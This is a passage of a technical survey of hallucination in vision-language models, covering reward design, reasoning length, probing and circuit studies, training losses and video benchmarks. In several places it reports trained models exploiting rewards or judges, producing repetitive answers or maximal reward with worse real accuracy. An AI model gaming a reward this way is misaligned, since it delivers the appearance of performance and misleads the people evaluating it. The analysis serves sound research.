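Pan and colleagues' caption reward relies on known answers. If the question is about the SUV's color, the caption "a black SUV next to a motorcycle" earns the full reward whether or not there is a motorcycle. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) instead tests the model with several checkable questions about the visual evidence for each problem, and rewards its reasoning only if it does well enough on them. This makes lucky guesses less likely to be rewarded, but it still can't catch false claims that the questions don't cover.

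Xiao and colleagues built lists of visual facts for 1,442 geometry problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problems, and a language model extracted facts such as the length of a line from its correct solutions. A manual check found 96% of these facts accurate. During training, a text-only judge marks which facts appear in an answer:

$$r_v = \frac{\text{listed facts that appear in the answer}}{\text{all listed facts}}$$

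The model also gets rewards for the right answer and format. It scored 54.3% on MathVerse, compared with 51.3% for plain GRPO. However, $r_v$ measures coverage of the listed facts and doesn't penalize false additions.

The training also showed how models exploit such rewards. With the fact reward alone, answers became repetitive, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for repetition. With a weak 7B judge, the reward quickly reached its maximum, but the trained model scored 46.1% on MathVerse, below the original 47.4%. Using a multimodal judge to score answers directly, instead of the fact lists, also gave worse results on most benchmarks, which they attribute to the model exploiting the judge.

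In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate rubric for each image and instruction. A judge scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and important criteria counted up to three times as much as minor ones. They used the scores to choose DPO pairs from the model's own answers, but the scores could also be used as rewards in GRPO. On three tests with diagrams, charts and science questions, the average rose from 81.1 to 82.7. When they chose pairs by the final outcome instead, the average fell to 75.8. Even with rubrics, the judge disagreed with the reference preference in about a quarter of test pairs, so a model trained on its scores would still have many mistakes to exploit.

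Wang and colleagues' method, PAPO, works without a judge. It hides a large part of the image, for example 60%, and adds a training term that favors answers whose probability drops when that part is hidden. This resembles mDPO's image comparison. Perception errors fell by 30.5% relative to plain GRPO, and the 7B model's average score rose from 58.8% to 61.7%. About three fifths of that gain came from a single counting test. The new term can also be exploited because it has no upper limit. A model can keep increasing it until its answers become incoherent, so Wang and colleagues had to add further terms to prevent this.

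### Longer reasoning and the image

As a reasoning model writes more, its own text makes up a larger share of the input it uses to predict the next word. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models gave less attention to the image than their base models did, and even less when the researchers made them reason for longer. In one example, a model correctly reported a gray wall after normal reasoning but got it wrong after extended reasoning.

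Accuracy usually rose as reasoning got longer and then fell, peaking at shorter lengths on perception tests than on mathematics tests. An empty reasoning section lowered accuracy on both. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the length of the reasoning predicts hallucination fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.776. But models may write more about hard questions, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the errors.

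Reasoning models often write that they will check the image again. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether they do. A model first reasoned about one image. The researchers then added a line such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning, and swapped the image for a similar one with a different correct answer. The table compares versions of Qwen3-VL trained for long reasoning ("Thinking") with ordinary ones ("Instruct"):

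| Model | Accuracy without a swap | After a swap | After a swap, with a user's request to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| 8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| 235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| 235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The Thinking models did better than the Instruct models in normal use but missed the swap more often. Keeping more of their earlier reasoning made them miss it more. A separate message from the user restored most of the accuracy, so their vision was good enough. Doubling the attention on the image raised the 8B Thinking model's score from 36.6% to 54.8%, which is good evidence that weak attention caused part of the failure. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) later found the same difference, with average scores of 35.6% for Thinking models and 53.9% for Instruct models on its own measure.

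The results show that a line such as "let me check the image again" is weak evidence that the model has checked anything. Relying on an earlier reading of the image is often reasonable, because images don't normally change in the middle of an answer. The results don't show how many mistakes this causes in ordinary use.

### When reasoning helps

The effect of reasoning depends a good deal on the task. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on 12 kinds of task. Reasoning lowered average performance by 4.6% on locating objects and 4.8% on counting them. It raised performance by 6.1% on mathematics, 2.9% on science and 4.9% on questions about several images. Reasoning seems to help when the model has to work out the answer from what the image shows, and to hurt when the model mainly has to look.

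That division has exceptions. Li, Fang and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL better at detecting false premises by training it with a combination of written reasoning and reinforcement learning. In *HalluWorld* (2026), where models answer questions about a supplied context, extended thinking cut Claude Opus 4.6's perceptual errors from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its errors about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. The drop in perceptual errors may not carry over to images, because rereading a text may be easier for a model than rechecking a photograph.

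Training can also make models better at checking themselves. *Reflect to Inform* (2026) trains a model on its own examples of re-examining the image and reports substantially fewer hallucinations, especially in long reasoning. *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (2026) reports better results from training a model to tie each check to a region of the image. The method needs a separate tool to find the regions and still has trouble with fine details, such as which attribute belongs to which object. These results are compatible with Shi and colleagues' findings, because the models in the swap test had not been trained this way.

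Checking is useful only if the model acts on the result. When Jin and colleagues blurred the part of an image that contained the answer, reasoning models expressed more doubt about what they saw but still rarely declined to answer. In one example, however, OpenAI's o3, which can crop and enlarge images while it reasons, zoomed in on the blurred area, found too little detail and declined to answer.

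## What studies inside the model show, and the training losses built on them

A model may give an unfaithful answer because its vision is weak or because it failed to use information it had, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. A better encoder would fix only weak vision.

To tell these apart, researchers study the numbers a model computes while answering. A language model has a few dozen layers, and each one updates every token's vector, called its hidden state. Within a layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and an MLP block processes each token separately. After the last layer, the output layer converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

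### What a linear probe can and cannot prove

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. To build one for dogs, they collect hidden states $h$ from photos with and without dogs and fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p(\text{dog}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

is high when there is a dog and low when there isn't. If the probe also works on new photos, the hidden states contain something that goes along with dogs.

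A linear probe trained to detect dogs from a model's hidden states could succeed by detecting grass if most of the dog photos show grass. Even if the probe does detect dogs, the model may not use that information when it answers. If the probe fails, the hidden states could still contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can't read. To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

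### Masked objects and the output layer

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, the 2025 study that found almost no false COCO objects in LLaVA-1.5's training captions, looks for the source of the model's errors with a benchmark called POPEv2, which uses 500 images from COCO's training set. The researchers covered one object in each image with a black box and checked that the object was no longer visible. They then asked the model whether the object was in the edited image, and asked the same question about the original.

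LLaVA-1.5-7B recognized 95.4% of the visible objects but correctly identified masked objects as absent in only 49.0% of cases. Larger models weren't always better. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on masked objects fell from 94.2% in the 2B version to 77.8% in the 7B and 64.2% in the 72B.

The researchers call this training bias because LLaVA-1.5 did better on a similar set of COCO images that it had not trained on. But a black box is an odd way to test whether a model recognizes that an object is absent. If a leash leads into the box, a dog is a reasonable guess, and a larger model may be better at making such guesses. Answering "yes" is still unfaithful by the definition used here, but the model could be inferring the object from the scene rather than recalling it from the training data.

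The probing experiment covers one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and one kind of object, dogs. The researchers trained probes on 7,000 ordinary photos, half of them with a dog, and tested them on 177 photos in which they had masked the dog. In the deepest layer tested, the probe on the image tokens correctly classified 94.9% of these photos as having no dog, and probes in earlier layers were more accurate. LLaVA's answers were correct for 80.8%, or 25 fewer photos. The researchers conclude that the hidden states are accurate but the output layer does not turn them into the right words.

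The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The probes averaged the hidden states of many tokens, but the output layer receives only the last token's. Information about the dog could be present in the image tokens but never reach the last token, which would be a failure of the attention blocks. A probe on the last token's final hidden state would test this more directly.

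The correct answer for every test photo is also "no", so a probe that leans toward "no" will score higher than a model that leans toward "yes", even if both have the same information.

### Unlearning false phrases

The study's remedy, Obliviate, trains only the output layer, which holds about 2% of the parameters. It works in four steps:

1. The model describes images from its own training data.
2. A CHAIR-style check finds objects that aren't in the image.
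3. The researchers cut out the phrase around each false object, such as "the room also contains a TV". They stop at punctuation or at a correctly named object, so that true content stays out.
4. Training makes these phrases less probable while the model continues to learn from the original target answers.

For false phrases $\delta$, each with an image $m$, a question $q$ and the preceding text $c$, the loss is

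$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \alpha \sum_{\delta} \log p_\theta(\delta \mid m, q, c)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the standard language modeling loss. The added term has no minus sign, so minimizing the loss lowers the probability of the false phrase. The term has no lower limit, since $\log p$ keeps falling as $p$ approaches zero, so $\alpha$ must be small. In one test on LLaVA-1.5-7B with $\alpha = 0.02$, 38.0% of descriptions contained a false object. With $\alpha = 0.05$, 49.8% did, which was worse than before training, and the model sometimes repeated itself.

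The table shows results before and after Obliviate. The "after" figures for visible objects are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right about masked objects | Right about visible objects | Descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0%, 84.2% | 95.4%, 82.0% | 46.7%, 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.2%, 80.0% | 92.8%, 85.8% | 17.7%, 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94.2%, 91.6% | 88.4%, 92.2% | 18.0%, 16.3% |
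| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.8%, 90.4% | 96.2%, 92.2% | 15.7%, 15.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.2%, 90.4% | 94.6%, 85.0% | 15.4%, 15.2% |

For LLaVA-1.5, most of the gain on masked objects comes from saying "yes" less often. The model now misses 18% of visible objects instead of under 5%, and $d'$, which measures how well it tells present objects from absent ones, rises only from about 1.7 to 1.9. The drop in false objects in its descriptions is more impressive, although the study doesn't report coverage. The newer models' descriptions hardly changed.

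The researchers also used the same approach to train all of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's parameters, and its F1 on POPEv2 fell from 81.9% to 80.4%. When they trained only the output layer, F1 rose to 83.4%. This suggests that the output layer is a convenient place to correct the error, but it doesn't prove that the error starts there, because a change at the last step can compensate for an earlier mistake.

### Information the model has but does not use

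Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how many errors models make even though they have the information they need. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photos and gave the models a list of possible answers.

For a yellow car, their probe takes the hidden states of the image tokens inside the car's bounding box at every layer, applies the model's own output layer to them, and measures how many other colors "yellow" outranks. A small classifier combines the scores. The image tokens come before the question, so the question can't influence them. A separate probe checks that the model has located the car.

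The probes found the right information in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let $u$ be the true share of errors in which the model had the information, and $n$ the share in which the probes found nothing. Then add noise to the object in each photo, and let $n'$ be the share in which the probes find nothing now. If the probes come up empty at least as often when the information is truly missing as they do on the noisy photos, then

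$$n \ge n'(1-u) \quad\text{and so}\quad u \ge 1 - \frac{n}{n'}$$

For LLaVA, $n$ is 15.6% and the bound is 77.5%, which implies that $n'$ is about 69%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

The bound can be wrong if the assumption behind it fails. For example, the probe might sometimes detect "yellow" because the object is a banana, not because the model registered its color. Noise makes the banana harder to recognize too, so the probe would more often fail to detect the color on noisy photos than on clear photos where color information is missing, and the bound would be too high.

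An intervention by Veikherman and colleagues gives some independent support. Increasing the model's attention to the object's region corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found the information and 12% of the others. It also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. The difference between the two correction rates is in the expected direction, but about three quarters of the errors that should have been fixable remained, perhaps because attention to that region is only one of the things that can go wrong.

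These results, like the gap between generating and verifying that motivated OSCAR, are consistent with the 2025 study's finding that models often have information they fail to use. But they are evidence against blaming the output layer, because that layer could usually pick out the right color from the image tokens, and a change to attention fixed some of the errors. Both findings suggest that the information often gets lost between the image tokens and the answer.

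The results seem harder to reconcile with *When Visual Signals Mislead*, which traced false "yes" answers about attributes mainly to the image signal. However, the two studies used different kinds of questions. A model may record that a car is yellow and still contain enough of a signal for "orange" to answer yes when someone suggests that color.

### Parts of the network that push toward false answers

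A circuit study tries to find which parts of a network cause a behavior. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, examined five models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-Vision, with a technique called activation patching:

1. Run the model on a question from POPE's adversarial set and save the output of every attention and MLP block.
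2. Run it again with enough noise in the image tokens to reduce its accuracy to chance.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one block's output from the clean run.
4. Measure how far this moves the model toward the correct answer.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues did this for 1,000 questions per model. Some blocks had a stronger effect when the model answered correctly, and others when it wrongly said "yes". They call the first group the grounding pathway and the second the hallucination pathway. Grounding blocks were mostly in the middle and later layers, while hallucination blocks clustered in the early layers and at the ends of the network.

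To test whether the hallucination blocks cause errors, the researchers scaled down the blocks' outputs, usually to a half or a quarter, and tested the models on 400 new questions. False "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy dropped by at most two percentage points. Scaling down randomly chosen blocks didn't help, and switching off the grounding blocks reduced accuracy to chance. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the model's computation and its answers changed. However, some of the numbers are small. LLaVA-1.6's 40% reduction was from 5.0% to 3.0%, a difference of at most eight answers.

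The study also compared scaling down the blocks with steering, which shifts hidden states along a direction found by a probe. Steering reduced false answers in every model it was tried on, but by less than scaling did. A direction that helps predict an error may therefore capture only part of what causes it.

Restoring a block moves the model toward whatever it answered in the clean run. When that answer was wrong, restoring a grounding block tended to push the model toward the false answer. This reversal would probably appear whatever had caused the error, so it is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that these blocks had come to follow the model's language habits.

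Liu and colleagues reduced errors substantially by changing only parts of the network before the output layer, so the output layer is unlikely to be the main source of errors in these models. They did not patch that layer, so they can't rule out that it contributes. The same change to earlier parts also reduced false answers about relations by 36% to 47% in three of the five models. It helped with attributes in only two of them, so errors about attributes may partly have a different cause.

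### Detectors that mostly track word position

Researchers also use internal signals to detect mentions of objects that are not in the image as a model writes. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven such detectors on descriptions by six models. Some use the model's token probabilities, some compare the hidden states of words and image regions, and some measure attention.

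They compared the seven internal detectors with a rule that ignores the image and the meaning of the words, and treats an object as more likely to be false the later it appears in a description. The rule had an average AUROC of 79.7%, or 80.5% when they divided the object's position by the description's length. The best internal detector averaged 81.3%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the length-adjusted rule beat all seven detectors.

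Two attention-based detectors seem to rely on an object's position in the description. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object in LLaVA-1.5-13B's descriptions, both detectors rated the object much less likely to be false. Replacing those sentences with generic text that didn't help identify the object had little effect, so position explained 93% of the change for one detector and 98% for the other. Both also did almost as well when given a blank image instead of the original. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, false objects appeared earlier and both detectors dropped to near chance.

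If developers used a detector of this kind to choose training answers, they would mostly be selecting for short descriptions, which have few late words.

Other signals do depend on the image. One detector applies the model's output layer to the image tokens, and its performance fell to chance or below when the image was blank. This is some evidence that Veikherman and colleagues' probe, which works similarly, picks up visual information. Combining all seven detectors with word position worked better than any of them alone, with an AUROC of 89% on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

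### Changing the loss and keeping the data

If models already have information they don't use, a different training loss might teach them to use it without any new data. In the usual loss, the instruction tokens count for nothing. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, count them too, in a method called LIT:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(\text{instruction} \mid \text{image}) - \log p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction})$$

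A model has to detect the SUV in the garage photograph to predict the question "What color is the SUV?", but it can often guess the answer from the question alone. Zhou, Hong and colleagues leave out stock phrases, such as requests for a one-word answer, because these are unrelated to the image.

They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same data with each loss:

| Measure | Usual loss | LIT |
|---|---|---|
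| Descriptions with a false object | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| False objects among those mentioned | 13.4% | 11.8% |
| MMHal-Bench, unfaithful answers | 68% | 53% |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial set | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| HallusionBench, qAcc | 10.3% | 10.8% |

Only the result on MMHal-Bench is large, and it amounts to about 14 of 96 questions. However, the method adds less than 1% extra computation, and it improved other abilities more. Across five model versions, captioning scores rose by 12% to 18% on average.

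A comparison of data types on a very small model fits this explanation. LIT helped most with question-and-answer data (21%), where the questions contain a lot of information about the image. It made no overall difference with data for locating objects, where the instructions are fixed templates with coordinates.

LIT might work badly with negative instructions. If the training data includes a request to zoom in on a bird that isn't in the photo, the loss would reward the model for producing the false premise. Zhou and colleagues trained on LLaVA's own instruction data, where false premises are rare, so their results don't show whether LIT has this problem.

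*Grounded Visual Factualization* (Morbiato, Romano and Persona, 2025) proposes a method, GVF, that penalizes factual mistakes more than other differences from the target answer. GVF attaches structured facts to each training example, such as a count of two apples, and adds a penalty whenever the model's answer contradicts one. Each type of fact, such as color or position, can have its own penalty weight. GVF also adds questions with false details for the model to correct.

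The paper provides no usable evidence that this works. Its introduction refers to "our fabricated experimental results", and some of the numbers are hard to explain as real scores. For example, it reports 31% accuracy on 30 questions about existence, which would mean 9.3 correct answers. Morbiato and colleagues also don't explain how they trained with the penalty, which counts the contradictions in a finished answer. A count changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient-based training can't use it directly, though reinforcement learning could use it as a reward.

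A related method, HD-DPO, includes weights in the training loss and uses them to adjust the model's attention to parts of the image. In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that HD-DPO reduced hallucination rates and outperformed existing fine-tuning methods on several benchmarks.

Adversarial training deliberately makes the task harder. In *Look Closer! An Adversarial Parametric Editing Framework for Hallucination Mitigation in VLMs*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compare a model's hidden states for faithful and unfaithful answers, and use the differences to select groups of parameters that seem prone to error. They then search for a prefix, text or vectors placed before the prompt, that makes the model use the image as little as possible. They fine-tune the selected parameters with this prefix in place, so that the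 model must learn to rely on the image despite it. They report fewer hallucinations both in generated text and in tests where the model judges a given claim. As with a probe, a difference in hidden states doesn't prove that the selected parameters cause the errors. Fine-tuning an equal number of randomly chosen parameters with the same prefix would show whether the selection matters.

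## Video: errors about events, order and time

A multimodal model answers questions about a video from a sample of still frames, often between 8 and 100. It can make the same mistakes as it does with photographs, and it can also be wrong about what someone did, in what order, for how long, and when the scene changed. Some of these errors come from misreading the frames, and others occur because the event isn't in the sampled frames.

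### What eight frames can show

If a model receives eight frames from a two-minute video, one every 15 seconds, an action that lasts 3 seconds has a 20% chance of appearing in at least one of them.

| What happens in the video | What the frames show | What a faithful answer can say |
|---|---|---|
| Between two frames, a man drops his phone and picks it up | Nothing unusual | The frames don't show whether he dropped it |
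| Between frames 4 and 5, one person loads a suitcase and another puts the bicycle on the roof | Both on the ground, then both on the car | Both things happened, in an unknown order |
| A woman makes one phone call | She is on the phone in frames 2 and 3 only | The call lasted between 15 and 45 seconds |
| The film cuts to a highway | The garage in frame 7, a highway in frame 8 | The scene changed, but not exactly when |

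The model's answer that the suitcase went in first may well be right about the video, but the frames don't support it. A test that checks answers only against the full video would count this guess as correct.

### Paired questions and paired videos

VideoHallucer asks two yes/no questions per test, one about something true of the video and one about something false. A model scores only if it gets both right, so one that always says "yes" fails, as it does on HallusionBench. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) describes 976 such pairs on 948 videos, covering objects and relations, order, details and facts. Wang reports in *VideoHallucer* that Video-ChatGPT, an early model that takes 100 frames, was right on 92.8% of the true questions, 10.4% of the false ones and 6.4% of the pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right.

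*EventHallusion* (2024) tests whether models describe what usually happens instead of what the video shows. In one of its videos, a sheep rides a skateboard. Of its 397 videos, 109 show rare events throughout, 193 mix rare and common events, and 95 come with questions that suggest an event that didn't occur.

*VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) pairs videos as well as questions. Li, Im and Fazli looked for clips that CLIP rates as very similar but DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, rates as different. In yes/no questions about actions, the model has to answer yes for the clip that shows the action and no for the other. To test order, they join two consecutive clips and ask which action came first. Four people also took the tests, each answering half of the questions.

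| | Action, yes/no | Action, multiple choice | Order | Scene changes (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 93.3% | 90.2% | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 91.0% | 82.0% | 71.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.3% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 64.0 |
| VILA-1.5 (13B, 8 frames) | 58.5% | 81.9% | 63.3% | 35.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video (34B, 32 frames) | 26.6% | 77.6% | 21.3% | 44.4 |

These models date from 2024. LLaVA-NeXT-Video did worse than guessing on order, probably because models noticed only one of the two actions in nearly half of all wrong answers. LLaVA-NeXT-Video received four times as many frames as VILA-1.5, so the number of frames alone doesn't explain the results. The gap between people and models is harder to interpret because Li, Im and Fazli don't report limiting people to the frames the models received.

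### Whether models notice that evidence is missing

*EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies which frames a model sees. Each of its 579 test cases pairs one question about which of two actions came first, such as turning on a lamp or opening a notebook, with several sets of frames from the same video. One set of four frames settles the order, and a second set of four usually doesn't. Two six-frame sets each add two frames to the second set. One adds the decisive frames, and the other adds uninformative ones. The model is prompted to answer "unclear" unless the images establish the order. Two annotators independently labeled a sample of 128 sets and agreed on 125, so people can usually tell from the frames whether the order is clear.

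| Model | Right when the frames settle the order | Says "unclear" when they don't | Right on every version of a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 91.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0% | 83.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 77.0% | 69.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6% | 32.9% | 23.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 81.3% | 0.9% | 3.1% |

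The strongest closed models have largely solved this task. Many open models can order events but rarely detect when they lack the evidence to do so. A test that forced them to choose an order would not reveal this weakness, and it would mark some of their guesses correct, since those guesses matched the true order more often than chance.

Open models mostly answered "unclear" when the frames showed neither action. In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the video and question the same and changed only which actions the frames showed. When the frames showed one of the two actions, nearly all the open models became 19 to 75 percentage points less likely to give the correct answer, "unclear", compared with 4 to 9 points for the closed models. Many open models also tended to answer that the visible action came first.

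Reasoning helped here, although it often hurts on tasks that mainly require looking, such as counting objects. It may have helped because the prompt states a rule that the model can check step by step. But reasoning also led to new errors. If an object was already in place in the first frame, reasoning models often concluded that someone had put it there earlier in the clip, when it could have been there all along.

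### When the sample misses the moment

In a long video, the relevant moment may take up a tiny share of the running time. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) used 2,522 questions about videos with a median length of 26 minutes. The evidence for a typical answer lasts 10 seconds. Sampling 16 evenly spaced frames would have about a one-in-ten chance of capturing it.

They tested three open systems and changed only which part of the video each one received. EVA and VideoMind normally choose a part themselves.

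| Part of the video | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moment with the evidence | 46.6% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| The system's own choice | 34.1% | 35.9% | n/a |
| The whole video | 27.0% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| A random moment of equal length | 29.0% | 31.4% | 30.6% |

Showing models the right moment instead of a random one raised accuracy by about 17 points. Many apparent failures of understanding are therefore failures to select the right moment. But every system still got more than half of the questions wrong even when shown the right moment. Replacing the frames from that moment with others from the same video hurt performance more than removing them, perhaps because the model can base an answer on plausible frames from the wrong moment.

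### How video instruction data are made

*Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) followed the usual method to create data for LLaVA-Hound, an early video model. GPT-4V wrote one detailed caption for each of 900,000 videos, based on ten evenly spaced frames. ChatGPT then wrote three questions and answers for each of 80,000 of these captions, without access to the videos.

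Errors can enter at each step:

- **Sampling:** the ten frames may miss a short action or leave the order of two events open.
- **Captioning:** GPT-4V has to turn still images into a continuous story, which invites it to fill the gaps with what usually happens.
- **Writing questions:** as with LLaVA's data, a mistake in the text can become a target answer.
- **Training:** the model may receive different frames from the captioner. LLaVA-Hound builds on Video-LLaVA, which normally takes eight, so a target answer could describe something that the model never received. This is a supervision-perception mismatch that better vision can't fix.

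Editing a video avoids part of the problem, because the editor knows what changed. For the DualityVidQA dataset, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hallucinations*, altered real clips, for example by making an object vanish halfway through. They gave a multimodal model each clip with a description of the edit, so it could write questions about events it might otherwise have missed. Other models checked the results. The training set has 144,000 questions, mostly about clips of 2 to 6 seconds.

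### Captions in place of the video

Zhang, Gui and colleagues also used their captions to make preference pairs. The model answered each of 20,000 questions six times, and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the caption and a reference answer. They paired an answer that scored at least 3 with one that scored below 3, which gave 17,000 pairs for under $20.

After DPO on these pairs, average accuracy on three video question sets rose from 62.7% to 70.8%. But ChatGPT also graded these tests, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that ChatGPT rates highly. When GPT-4V judged answers from the video frames, it agreed with ChatGPT's preferences a little over 70% of the time, excluding ties, but this check can't detect errors about events between the frames.

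### Shuffled and reversed clips

Another way to make pairs is to keep the answer and change the video, much as mDPO does with images. *PaMi-VDPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B to assign an answer a higher probability with the original clip than with an altered one. The paper tested shuffling or reversing the frames, sampling them at a different rate, cropping them, and substituting another clip from the same or a different video. Using another clip from the same video worked best, adding 3.5 points on VideoHallucer, but it lowered results on general tests by 1.1 points. Reversing the clip added 1.0 point on VideoHallucer.

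Reversing a video often leaves the right answer unchanged. If the question is about the color of the SUV, "black" is still correct for the reversed video, but the loss lowers the probability of that answer for the reversed video anyway. Ding and colleagues therefore made two altered clips for each question and gave more weight to the one that changed the model's output more. The table compares training methods on the same 10,000 examples. The last column is calculated from the first two.

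| Training | Basic questions right | False questions right | Both right | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 1.3 |
| Supervised | 85.1% | 61.1% | 50.1% | 1.3 |
| DPO on pairs of answers | 81.9% | 66.2% | 51.2% | 1.3 |
| One altered clip | 75.5% | 67.9% | 51.1% | 1.2 |
| Two weighted clips | 82.8% | 69.9% | 53.8% | 1.5 |

With one altered clip, the model mostly learned to say "no" more often. Only the weighted version clearly improved the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

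The method did less well when Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *CounterVid*. It added one point on VideoHallucer but lowered accuracy on their own test from 57.8% to 47.5%.

### Generated clips of different actions

Poppi and colleagues argue that shuffled frames are too artificial to teach a model about actions. They started from one frame of a real video and had Claude propose several plausible next actions. An image editor drew the end of each action, and a video generator filled in about three seconds between the two images. The clips share a setting but show different actions, and joining them in different orders produces questions about sequence. In a sample of 300 pairs, reviewers judged 5.4% wrong and 6.8% ambiguous, with the most problems in tasks that require a full ordering.

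Their method, MixDPO, trains on about 26,000 pairs, 70% of which contrast two videos and 30% two answers. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | VidHalluc, order | EventHallusion | VideoHallucer | Video-MME (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 70.1% | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Supervised, on real captions | 82.7% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 61.5% |
| Pairs of answers only | 87.8% | 72.7% | 55.1% | 61.4% |
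| MixDPO | 90.5% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 61.5% |

MixDPO reached the human score on VidHalluc's order test without losing general ability. But most of the gain came from ordinary pairs of answers, and the remaining 2.7 points are about 16 questions. The training also resembles the test, since both use questions about the order of joined short clips. Another model, InternVL3-9B, rose from 39.3% to 83.5% with pairs of answers alone, and it seems to have learned the task format more than how to see order.

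### Reinforcement learning on video

Reinforcement learning has had mixed results. In Gong and colleagues' tests, Video-R1, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-VL, answered both questions correctly in 42.6% of VideoHallucer's question pairs, against 49.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It accepted more true claims but also more false ones. It also did worse on ARGUS (Rawal, 2025), which checks free-form descriptions for false claims and omissions, but its accuracy on a third benchmark, ELV-Halluc, was one point higher.

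Huang and colleagues designed the questions so that guessing from habit would fail. After supervised training, they used reinforcement learning in which the model answered the same question about an original clip and an edited version with a different right answer. They scaled the rewards so that both clips had equal influence. On their own test, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B got both answers right for 52.8% of pairs, compared with 58.7% after supervised training and 76.8% after reinforcement learning. Scores on four general video tests rose by one to six points. Ordinary GRPO, without the scaling, reached 74.6% on the paired test, so the paired data probably mattered more than the scaling.

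A comparison of data types shows how a benchmark can mislead:

| Training clips | Both answers right, own test | EventHallusion |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.8% | 33.5% |
| Real only | 29.0% | 29.4% |
| Edited only | 13.1% | 57.5% |
| Both, in pairs | 70.6% | 49.0% |

Training only on edited clips gave the best EventHallusion score but the worst score on the paired test. The model may have learned to predict strange events, which helps on a benchmark that contains many of them.

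Frame sampling causes a further problem for GRPO. *FrameGRPO* (2026) points out that all the sampled answers to a question normally use the same frames. If those frames miss the event, every answer is a guess, and training reinforces whichever guesses happen to be right. FrameGRPO generates some of the answers from fewer frames, so the visual evidence varies between answers.

### What carries over from images

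Preference training and the idea of comparing visual inputs both carry over from images to video, although altered clips need more care than altered images. Image instruction data carry over in part. In Zhang, Gui and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on video captions and image instructions, but not video instructions, scored 66.0% on questions about videos from familiar sources, while one also trained on video instructions scored 66.1%. On unfamiliar sources, the scores were 49.3% and 56.5%, respectively.

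The size of the gains is less certain, because results depend heavily on the test setup. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.5% on VideoHallucer in tests by Pan and colleagues, 49.6% in tests by Gong and colleagues, and 54.1% in tests by Poppi and colleagues. That range is wider than any VideoHallucer gain from the preference methods here. The same model's published scores on EventHallusion are 33.5% and 70.1%. Differences in frames, prompts and scoring could contribute.

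Even within one study, a higher score could mean that a model reads its frames better or that it guesses better what happens between them. EvOrderBench can distinguish these two explanations, but Feng and colleagues didn't test any of the models trained in these preference and paired-video experiments.

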